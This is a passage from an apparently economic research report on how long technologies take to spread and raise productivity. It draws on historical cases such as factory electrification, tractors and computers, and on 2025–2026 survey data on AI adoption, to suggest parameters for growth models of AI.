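These figures are about hiring, which can be much more concentrated than use. A dentist in Nebraska can store records in the cloud without advertising for a cloud engineer. Kalyani and colleagues also note that employers stop naming a technology once everyone takes it for granted. So 50 years overstates how long a technology takes to spread, but the figures do show that one can arrive in a country almost immediately and still take decades to reach most of it. The study's measurements of this pace combine technologies of different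 ages, so they don't show whether newer ones spread faster.

### A range for AI

For a rich country, a defensible adoption lag is 5 to 12 years, counted from 2017. The middle of the range, 8 to 10 years, comes from the two long-run percentage trends. The upper end comes from Fink and colleagues' trend for advanced economies before 1990, which excludes mobile networks. The lower end matches Comin and Hobijn's estimate for the internet in the United States and their average for MRI scanners across 12 mostly rich countries. Only the mobile network data would support a lower figure.

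The count should start in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, because most of the historical dates refer to a patent, a prototype or a first demonstration. The transformer is a closer match for the first microprocessor-based computer than ChatGPT is, since ChatGPT was already a mass-market product when it came out in 2022. Counting from 2017 puts arrival between 2022 and 2029. Fink and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023, which places generative AI at the early end of that range. A modeller who starts from ChatGPT should set the lag in rich countries close to zero, because adding eight years to 2022 would put arrival in 2030, long after hundreds of millions of people had started using generative AI.

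The trend is less reliable for developing countries, because truncation leaves out the slowest adopters. A cautious modeller could include a slow case with a lag of 14 to 17 years, Comin and Hobijn's estimate of how long personal computers and mobile phones took to reach Sub-Saharan Africa.

None of these trends justifies shortening the spread time at work. The American record supports a starting value of 26 to 28 years, and a modeller needs a reason specific to AI to use a lower one.

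## Which parts of a historical lag carry over to AI

Electric motors took 26 years to spread through American factories, but the figure alone doesn't show why. Power was expensive at first, so many factory owners were right to wait. Others would have gained from motors but lacked credit, information or a nearby power station. Some installed motors years before they rearranged their factories to make good use of them.

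A modeller who uses the 26-year lag in a model of AI includes the delays from all of these causes. If AI in the model gets better and cheaper every year, the model already accounts for the years users wait for AI to become worth using, so adding the lag counts those years twice.

Suppose the typical firm could not profit from an older technology until 15 years after its invention, and then took another ten years to install it, for a total lag of 25 years. If AI in the model becomes profitable for the typical firm in 2032, only the ten years of installation should be added, which puts adoption in 2042. Adding the full 25 years would put it in 2057 and count the wait for profitability twice.

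### Tractors without frictions

The farm tractor is a famous case of slow adoption. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. After inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so price alone doesn't explain why farmers bought tractors more slowly in the 1920s. Economists have attributed the slower adoption to scarce credit, uncertain crop prices and small farms.

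Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, reproduce the slow spread without any of these obstacles. Farmers in their model can rent tractors, horses and land in perfect markets, so nobody needs a loan or a large farm to use a tractor. Each year they choose the most profitable mix. Two things change over time:

- **Quality.** Manuelli and Seshadri estimate tractor quality from the prices and features of almost every model made between 1919 and 1955. Their index more than doubles between 1920 and 1955, while the average price rises only modestly.
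- **Wages.** Horses need more labour than tractors for the same work, so cheap labour favours horses. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

With the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model produces an S-shaped curve close to the real one. If wages are held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. If tractor quality is held at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe, especially after 1940.

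The result depends on how easily tractors can replace horses. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5, so when tractor work becomes 1% cheaper relative to horse work, farmers raise the ratio of tractor to horse work by about 5.5%. When they set this and the model's other elasticities to 1, the model predicts far too few tractors.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri estimate the elasticities from the same history that the model then reproduces, and choose other parameters to match the number of tractors, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960. They also use five-year averages of prices and wages, which they say partly make up for the model's lack of adjustment costs. So the study shows that quality and wages *can* explain slow adoption, but it doesn't rule out frictions. They cite Sally Clarke's estimate that in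 the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one and hadn't.

An immature technology can also be good at only a few things. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* reports that the first tractors suited only some field operations and crops. They spread quickly in those uses, but farmers didn't adopt them for others until more versatile machines were available. A single curve for all farms hides this because it combines the fast adoption in some uses with the lack of adoption in others.

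### What to leave out of an AI model

GATE and Davidson's takeoff model already include this kind of immaturity, because the share of tasks that AI can do in them rises with computing power and better algorithms, much as the tractor's range of uses widened. A delay L added to GATE by replacing f(t) with f(t − L) should therefore cover only frictions and reorganisation. A model with a fixed level of AI capability has no other way to represent the years of immaturity, so the full historical lag may be appropriate there.

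If wages in the model respond to AI, the model may also already include the incentive that rising wages gave farmers to replace horses. AI that pushes wages down could even slow its own adoption, just as low wages probably helped keep horses on farms in the early 1930s.

Electricity's lag also includes years when the technology was immature. According to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The two later rates imply that power in 1920 cost about a fifth of its 1902 price in real terms. The main components of a universal supply system were not in place until about 1902 or 1903. Some of the 26 years therefore reflect the high price of power, though nobody can say exactly how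 many, because an owner's decision to electrify depended on both the price of power and the state of the factory.

Hybrid corn roughly shows how long frictions last on their own. It took about 4 years to spread in Iowa and 13 in Tennessee. Those figures exclude most of the wait for suitable seed, and farmers didn't have to rebuild anything to plant it. Four to 13 years is therefore a reasonable range for a product that is ready when it arrives and fits into existing work. The range may be slightly too long, because breeders kept improving the seed as it spread.

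### The dynamo and the factory

Reorganisation is harder to see in adoption data, because a factory counts as electrified as soon as it has motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how little the first motors changed. In a steam-powered factory, iron or steel shafts about three inches thick ran the length of each ceiling and drove the machines through belts. The whole system turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

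Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, owners used electric line-shaft drive, which replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement next to the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Group drive, with a motor for each cluster of machines, came next, followed by unit drive, with a motor for each machine. Manufacturers had started building plants with new power layouts by the mid-to-late 1890s, but some older plants kept their electric line shafts until the 1960s.

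Electric motors still provided only 11% of factory power in 1904. Their share passed 50% around 1919, and TFP growth in manufacturing then rose from under 1% a year to over 5%.

David argues that this timing is partly a matter of algebra, because a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after adoption passes 50%. A simple version shows why. Let A be the share of output made with the new technology, and let the technology cut the cost of each unit by a fraction c. Average cost is then proportional to 1 − cA, and productivity grows at the rate

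$$\frac{c}{1 - cA}\,\frac{dA}{dt}$$

If A follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, growth is fastest when

$$A = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - c}}{c}$$

That is 50% for a very small saving, 53% if the technology cuts costs by a fifth and 59% if it halves them.

However, productivity growth rises gradually to its peak at 50% adoption. With a small saving, growth at 25% adoption is already three-quarters of its maximum. The algebra alone can't explain a jump from under 1% to over 5%.

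Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 20 percentage points between 1899 and 1909, 28 points in the next decade and 25 points in the 1920s. If every motor had brought the same gain, productivity should have grown about as fast in the 1910s as in the 1920s. Because productivity surged in the 1920s, the gain per motor must have risen, or something else must have raised productivity too. David finds that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of secondary motors, which drove machines on the factory floor. This fits the move to unit drive.

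The figures for capital also fit this account. According to Devine's table, output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 52% over the next ten years. Owners who added motors to their old shafting were paying for two systems, whereas unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, let them remove the shafting. David and Wright find that the ratio of capital to output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups in the 1920s.

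Most of this evidence compares whole industries, because the census records of individual factories no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses state reports on individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926.

The surge was also much smaller outside manufacturing. David and Wright report that TFP rose 76% in manufacturing over the decade, but 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year. A model of the whole economy should use the economy-wide figure as its target.

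### The same delay with computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. David puts total factor productivity growth at 0.11% a year for 1988 to 1996. The National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994) reports that several scholars looked systematically for an overall gain from computers and could not find one. Productivity growth then sped up from 1995 to 2005.

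David had argued since about 1990 that the disappointment was premature. Computers provided 0.56% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so by the late 1980s they had spread about as far as electric motors had at the start of the century. He also calculated that the two spread at almost the same pace, with secondary motors' share of factory power growing by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914 and computers' share of equipment services growing by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997.

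The match is less exact than it seems because David extrapolated the 1997 figure from earlier data. The last estimate is 18.4% for 1992, and up to that year the computer share grew by 31% a year. David also warns against reading much into such coincidences and says they don't show how quickly computers will spread.

Many companies at first used personal computers as terminals for the mainframe they already had, much as factory owners had connected electric motors to old shafting. Businesses also had to pay for support and training, and David cites estimates that owning a personal computer could cost ten times its purchase price once these were included.

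### A number for the productivity delay

Published figures for the productivity delay often count from the technology's invention. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who find delays of nearly 50 years for steam in the United States and about 25 years each for electricity and computers. These delays include much of the time the technology took to spread, so a modeller who adds a separate estimate of that time counts the overlapping years twice.

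A better starting point for measuring the productivity delay is the midpoint of the technology's spread. If each user got the full gain at once, productivity would grow fastest at about that date. The delay is the time from that midpoint to the middle of the actual productivity surge.

| | Motors in factories | Computers at work |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption reaches 10% of its ceiling | 1902 | 1972 |
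| Midpoint of the spread | 1915 | 1986 |
| Fast productivity growth | 1919–1929 | 1995–2005 |
| Productivity delay | 9 years | 14 years |
| Productivity delay if the ceiling is 100% | 5 years | 2 years |

The first two rows come from the logistic curves fitted earlier, with ceilings of 86% for motors and 60% for computers. Raising the ceilings to 100% moves the midpoints later and shortens both delays. About ten years is a reasonable central value, but the range is wide.

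A growth model can include the delay by making output depend on the adoption share P years earlier, A(t − P), instead of the current share, A(t). This makes a large difference while adoption is rising. At the midpoint of adoption, half of the eventual users have adopted. If adoption grows at the rate it did for factory motors, output at that date reflects only 18% of eventual users with a nine-year delay, and only 9% with a 14-year delay.

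The delay P depends on what A measures. If A is the share of firms that have AI, a delay of several years makes sense, because firms can have AI before they reorganise around it, as factories did with electric motors. If A is the share of work that firms have already redesigned around AI, much of the reorganisation has happened by the time the work is counted, so P should be close to zero.

Some of the delay may also exist only in the statistics, because official figures leave out much of what firms invest in training and new procedures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that output missing from the statistics because of AI may already have amounted to 0.55% in 2017. A model should include this part of the delay only if it is modeling measured GDP rather than actual output.

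Countries that adopt later may not have to wait as long for productivity gains. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain this by a follower's ability to copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, though this was a smaller gain than in America. So a world model shouldn't automatically add the full American productivity delay to every other country's adoption lag.

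### Will AI spread faster?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much of this history to repeat itself. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. They divide progress into four steps, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train AI models.
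2. Companies turn it into products.
3. People and firms choose to use them.
4. Organisations, laws and norms change to suit.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so better AI speeds up only part of the process. A bank that gets a more capable model still has to decide who checks its work, who is liable for its mistakes and which jobs to change. Experience from real use also feeds back into research, and if developers need that experience to improve AI, slow adoption also slows gains in capability. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, instead assumes that superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a lab.

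AI might spread faster than earlier technologies for three reasons. First, although AI needs data centres, most users can reach it through a phone or computer they already own. Electrification needed power stations, cables and motors, and computerisation needed a machine on every desk. Second, AI takes instructions in ordinary language, so new users don't need to learn a programming language or a set of menus. Third, AI can help with its own deployment by connecting itself to a firm's databases, cleaning up records and drafting new procedures.

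The first two differences mainly reduce frictions, and ChatGPT's rapid growth to hundreds of millions of users worldwide is good evidence that these differences matter. But user numbers count people who have tried a tool, so they are weak evidence of how firms organise their work.

AI's help with deployment matters more for the productivity delay, because it could make reorganisation itself cheaper. It is also central to the disagreement over whether AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post by oliviahelens, describes the normal-technology view as rejecting the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. The post argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

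How much AI could shorten an adoption lag depends on what causes the lag. Capable AI agents could greatly speed up technical work, such as rewriting old software. But some manufacturers were already building better factory layouts in the 1890s, and others kept their line shafts for decades because the old plant still worked, not because they lacked good designs.

Falling deployment costs can even lead firms to delay adoption. If AI halves the $1 million fixed cost in the earlier example, the extra yearly profit needed to justify adopting falls from $100,000 to $50,000. But if the firm expects the cost to keep falling by 20% a year, it needs $150,000 to justify adopting now.

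Medicine offers some evidence for the slower view. In 2025 the magazine Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It had also hired 55% more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. This shows that an organisation can adopt a lot of AI without replacing the workers it was supposed to replace. It isn't evidence that adoption is slow, because the Mayo Clinic is a single hospital and an enthusiastic adopter.

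The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts coding assistants with diagnostic systems, which are being adopted more slowly. Coding supports the view that AI can avoid historical lags, while diagnosis supports the view that those lags carry over. Code is digital and easy to test, and a developer can often start using an assistant without waiting for a regulator.

Expert opinion has moved towards faster deployment. In the survey of researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the gap between human-level AI and the full automation of labour is 69 years. It was 104 years in a survey held a year earlier. Between the two surveys, the expected date for human-level AI came forward by 13 years and the date for full automation by 48. A 35-year change in one year suggests that researchers don't have a firm view of how long deployment takes, so the surveys are a poor basis for setting a model's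 lag parameter.

Both sides could be right about different parameters. AI could reach most workers within a few years and still take decades to change how firms operate. In that case, a modeller who shortened the spread time would also have to raise the productivity delay above nine years. For factory motors, the middle of the productivity surge came 22 years after adoption reached 10% of its ceiling. If AI had a spread time of ten years but reorganisation still took 22, adoption would reach its midpoint five years after the 10% mark, and the productivity delay would be 17 years. Keeping the delay at nine years assumes that firms will also reorganise faster, and so far the evidence for that comes mainly from software.

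## What surveys of generative AI use measure

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI in some form. Each of these figures could be called the adoption rate, and they can all be right because they count different things. But a growth model usually needs the share of the economy's work that people do with AI, which was only about 5% of working hours in August 2026.

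### The main sources

The largest survey is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who analyse the AI questions in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report a response rate of only about 10% for the winter of 2025–26, but still about 117,000 responses.

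The Real-Time Population Survey covers people instead of firms. It collects 5,000 to 6,000 online responses a quarter from adults aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the share of employed adults who say they use generative AI for their job. The question has been in the survey since August 2024.

In November 2025, 1,032 business executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported which of seven kinds of AI their firms used, from large language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions in surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Its American data come from the Atlanta Fed, so the two sources aren't independent.

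Ramp runs a platform that businesses use to manage their spending, so it can see what they buy. Its index counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

| Source | Who is asked | What counts as use | Period | Weighting | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | US businesses with employees, except farms | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | Every firm counts equally | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
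| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for one's job | None given | Represents all workers | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Atlanta Fed survey | US executives | Any of seven kinds of AI at the firm | None given | By employment | 78% (November 2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The same kinds of AI | Current use | Average of four countries | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
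| Ramp | Nobody; Ramp observes payments by US customers | A payment for AI | One month | Share of Ramp's sample | 55.9% (September 2026) |

The Ramp figure covers only Ramp's customers, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes it as the share of "all businesses". At about the same date, the BTOS figure for American employers in general was 24.6%. Benaich adds that payments data miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

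Surveys of big companies give even higher numbers. Benaich cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

### Why the figures were 18%, 41% and 78%

A survey that counts every firm equally gives a lower figure for AI use than one that weights firms by their number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the 95% of American firms with fewer than 50 employees employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ 56%.

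In a hypothetical economy with ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 110 employees, 20 of whom use it. So 10% of firms and 10% of workers use AI, but 55% of workers are employed at a firm that uses it.

Bonney and colleagues calculate from the BTOS that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms had 32% of employment. Weighting by employment therefore closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures. Other figures from the two surveys help to explain the rest.

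| What the figure counts | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | BTOS |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% | BTOS |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employment | 41% | BTOS |
| Firms that use large language models, weighted by employment | 54% | Atlanta Fed |
| Firms that use any of seven kinds of AI, weighted by employment | 78% | Atlanta Fed |

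The last step, from 54% to 78%, comes from the Atlanta Fed's broad definition of AI, under which a warehouse with robots counts as an adopter even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot. For modelling generative AI, 54% is the better figure.

Allen thinks the gap is probably mostly due to the surveys sampling different firms and counting different units. The Census figures suggest that these differences explain less than half of the gap. Even among firms with 250 or more employees, only about 30% told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI. In the Atlanta Fed's unweighted sample, 69% of firms used it, although 38% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. A different mix of firm sizes therefore can't explain the difference between 30% and 69%.

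Survey results must therefore depend a lot on the questions and on who answers them. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may think the Census Bureau means substantial use, because it originally worded the question to exclude minor uses. About 10 or 11% of BTOS respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives probably know more about their firms, but they may feel pressure to say they use AI.

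Both can be checked against the worker survey, in which 41% of workers used generative AI. Anyone who uses AI for a job works somewhere that AI is in use, so the share of the workforce at AI-using firms should be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI. The Atlanta Fed's 54% for language models meets this condition, but the employment-weighted BTOS figure of 32% is too low. Even the 41% for firms whose workers use AI in their tasks could match the worker survey only if every employee of those firms used it.

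Some of the mismatch may arise because the BTOS excludes government employees and people who work for themselves. A more likely explanation is that many businesses don't know about their employees' use of AI or don't think it counts. Bonney and colleagues find workers using AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it. The BTOS is therefore a better measure of what firms regard as their own use of AI than of whether anyone there uses it.

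The surveys agree much better on which industries are ahead. Allen gives these figures for late 2025:

| Industry | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

Industries rank in almost the same order in both columns, so a modeller can be fairly confident about the differences between them even without knowing the right level of use for the whole economy.

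### Two changes to the Census question

The BTOS is the longest regular series on AI use by firms, but the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", wording meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share of businesses that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI "in any of its business functions".

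The share was 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census data. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in about two months.

Rescaling the old figures to match the new ones doesn't work well either, because the change affected industries differently. Allen finds that measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. A manufacturer that uses AI to write advertisements but not on the production line would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The safest choice is to treat the two series as separate.

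Adoption has kept rising under the new question. Because each business answers only once every 12 weeks, an average of six consecutive surveys is more reliable than a single one. In Kent Applied's figures, adoption averaged 17.9% over the first six surveys, up to late January 2026, and 23.3% over the six up to early October. Firms had predicted this growth fairly well. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and by July almost that many were.

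The Census Bureau changed its question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October, the question has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The old examples included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones include "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding".

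The new wording has caused no obvious break in the results so far. The share was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new. These figures are slightly below trend, since adoption had been growing by about half a percentage point per survey since July. But the share has moved by more than this without a change in wording, falling 1.4 points between two surveys in February 2026. Several more surveys are needed to tell whether the new term has made some businesses less likely to answer yes.

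### How much people use AI

Firms that use AI often use it very little. Yotzov and colleagues find that 69% of firms use AI and that more than two-thirds of executives use it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week. An executive's own use may not be typical of the firm, since a programmer at the same company could use AI all day. However, 89% of the executives say that AI has had no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the past three years. They expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

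Using Census data, Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of AI-using firms use it in no more than three business functions, most commonly sales and marketing. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15% trained their staff and another 15% built new workflows. Most firms seem to be at the same stage as the factory owners who connected an electric motor to their old shafts. If most of the gains come from reorganisation, it isn't surprising that so few executives report any.

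The most useful data for a growth model are workers' reports of how many hours they use AI and how much time it saves them. The table combines figures from Bick and colleagues, the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, all from the Real-Time Population Survey.

| Measure | 2024, start of series | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
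|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

In a 40-hour week, the August figures amount to about two hours of AI use and 50 minutes saved for the average worker, including those who don't use AI. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about five hours a week with AI and save about two hours, or about 24 minutes per hour of use.

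Workers estimate these savings themselves, and few people have timed the same task with and without AI. Output rises by about 2% if workers use the saved time for equally productive work, but it may not rise at all if they take longer breaks.

Other surveys suggest a similar picture, though their levels differ. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data from August 2026 in which about 55% of workers use AI on the job. That is well above Bick and colleagues' figure, perhaps because "AI" covers more than generative AI. About a third of these workers say it shortens their work by one to two hours. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

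Daily use is much less common than occasional use. Allen reports that in November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week. A modeller who treats all 41% as full adopters will greatly overstate AI's contribution.

Reported use in the worker survey fell from 45.2% to 40.5% between May and August 2026. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, notes that this was the first decline since late 2024 and has found no one who can explain it. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop in a sample of this size. But the share of firms using AI rose over the same months, so a change in who answered the worker survey seems at least as likely as a real fall in use.

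Estimates from this survey have moved by that much before. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* gives the share of adults using generative AI, at work or at home, as 39.4% in the first published results. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* now puts it at 45% for August 2024, when the survey began asking about AI. It is therefore sensible to allow for an error of five points either way in any single quarter.

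Hours of use also miss a growing amount of work that AI agents do alone. If a worker spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent, which then works for three hours, the worker may report ten minutes of use. This probably matters little for the average worker so far. Brown cites a survey by Wharton, a business school, in which two-thirds of company departments said they used AI agents but only 17% let an agent finish a task without a person approving each step. As that share grows, modellers will need a measure of the work that AI does unattended, such as the amount of text it processes.

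### Comparing AI with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming find that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took. VentureBeat describes earlier results in which 39.4% of adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. Bick and colleagues attributed the faster spread to use at home, where AI's low cost and portability probably helped.

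The comparison starts from the release of two mass-market products, the IBM PC in August 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The government survey data used earlier to fit a curve for computers also allow tests of other starting dates. Interpolating between the survey's 1989 and 1993 figures suggests that 44% of workers used computers by about late 1992. Generative AI passed 44% in about March 2026.

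| Start dates | Computers: years to 44% | Generative AI: years to 44% | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (2022) | 11.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| First microprocessor-based computer (1973) and transformer (2017) | 19.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| IBM PC (1981) and transformer (2017) | 11.3 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because it counts computers from a product and AI from an invention. With matching start dates, AI adoption is still two to three times as fast. Counting computers from the IBM PC also understates AI's lead, because many offices already had terminals by then.

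Another test avoids start dates by measuring how long each technology took to get from one adoption share to another. Generative AI went from 33.3% of workers to 45.2% in 21 months. Computers took about 5.2 years to cover the same range, which again makes AI three times as fast. However, if the August 2026 figure is right, AI took two years to go from 33.3% to 40.5%, while computers took about 3.1 years, which makes AI only about 1.5 times as fast. Because one quarter's unexplained figure can halve the estimate, it is too early to build a model around "three times as fast".

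The evidence for the internet is thinner but similar. About 40% of workers used the internet at work in October 2003, at most nine years after the release of Netscape's browser and 20 years after the internet's invention, dated to 1983. Generative AI reached 41% three years after ChatGPT and eight years after the transformer, so it spread up to three times as fast counting from the product's release and up to two and a half times as fast counting from the invention. These are upper limits because the internet may have passed 40% before the 2003 survey.

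All these comparisons count users and do not measure how much they used the technology. AI's lead is also partly due to the computers and internet connections that most office workers already had by 2022. These helped people start using AI sooner but did not help firms reorganise sooner.

### Matching surveys to models

The right survey depends on what the adoption share A stands for in the model.

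| Model variable | Best source | Typical use in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | BTOS, weighted by employment | Firms that decide whether to pay the fixed cost of adopting |
| Share of workers | Real-Time Population Survey | A law of motion for the number of users |
| Share of work hours | Hours of use in the same survey | An adoption share that multiplies AI's effect on output |
| Share of tasks | Task-level data from the same survey | Models of automation such as GATE |
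| Share of firms that pay for AI | Ramp | AI companies' revenue and investment |

For firms, the employment-weighted BTOS figure is usually better than the headline one, because a large firm contributes more to output than a small one. The Atlanta Fed's figures don't fit any row well, but Allen recommends them as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work. Ramp's index can show whether more businesses are paying for AI, but a model of investment also requires data on how much they pay.

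Using the wrong survey share can greatly overstate the gain in output. The closest survey equivalent to the x in Davidson's 1/(1 − x) rule is the share of work hours saved. At 2.1%, it multiplies output by about 1.02. Using the share of workers instead, 40.5%, would multiply output by about 1.68, and using the Atlanta Fed's 78% would multiply it by about 4.5.

Task shares are the hardest to measure. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the first estimates of adoption for individual tasks from a national survey, and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI for a great many tasks, but for most of these, fewer than half of the people who do the task use AI for it. Brown reports that adoption exceeds 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks. A modeller who counts a task as automated once some workers use AI for it will therefore get a very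 high share, but requiring half of them to use it will give a share near zero. It is better to average the adoption shares of all tasks, weighted by the hours people spend on each.

A modeller also can't assume that workers use AI wherever it can help. Bick and colleagues compared their results with published scores of how well AI can help with each task, and the scores explained only part of the variation in use. Records of chatbot conversations are not a good substitute for the survey, because they don't show the user's job and too many conversations tend to end up in generic categories shared by many occupations. GATE already tracks the share of tasks that AI can do, but it still needs an estimate of how much of that share people actually use AI for, and the task survey is the best place to start looking for one.

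## Fitting an adoption curve to a few years of AI data

The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months. A logistic curve that levels off at 50% of firms fits this rise about as well as one that levels off at 100%, but by October 2031 the first curve reaches 48% and the second reaches 80%.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Long before the midpoint m, the exponential in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so

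$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}} \approx K e^{k(t-m)} = \left(K e^{-km}\right) e^{kt}$$

This is exponential growth at the rate k. The ceiling K appears only in the product Ke^(−km), which stays the same if K doubles and the midpoint m comes ln 2/k years later. With k at 0.5 per year, a curve that will stop at 40% starts out just like one that will stop at 80% and reach its midpoint 1.4 years later.

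Once adoption is a sizeable fraction of the ceiling, k becomes uncertain too. A short series mostly shows the current growth rate g. Since g = k(1 − A/K), any pair of k and K will match it if

$$k = \frac{g}{1 - A/K}$$

Only the rate at which growth slows down can separate these pairs, and measuring that takes a long or very precise series.

The problem is worse if the true curve isn't logistic. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that grow exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling. Even perfect data from the first half aren't enough to predict where such a curve will level off. A similar problem arises if early adopters behave differently from everyone else, because the early data cover only the early adopters.

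### The Census figures for all firms

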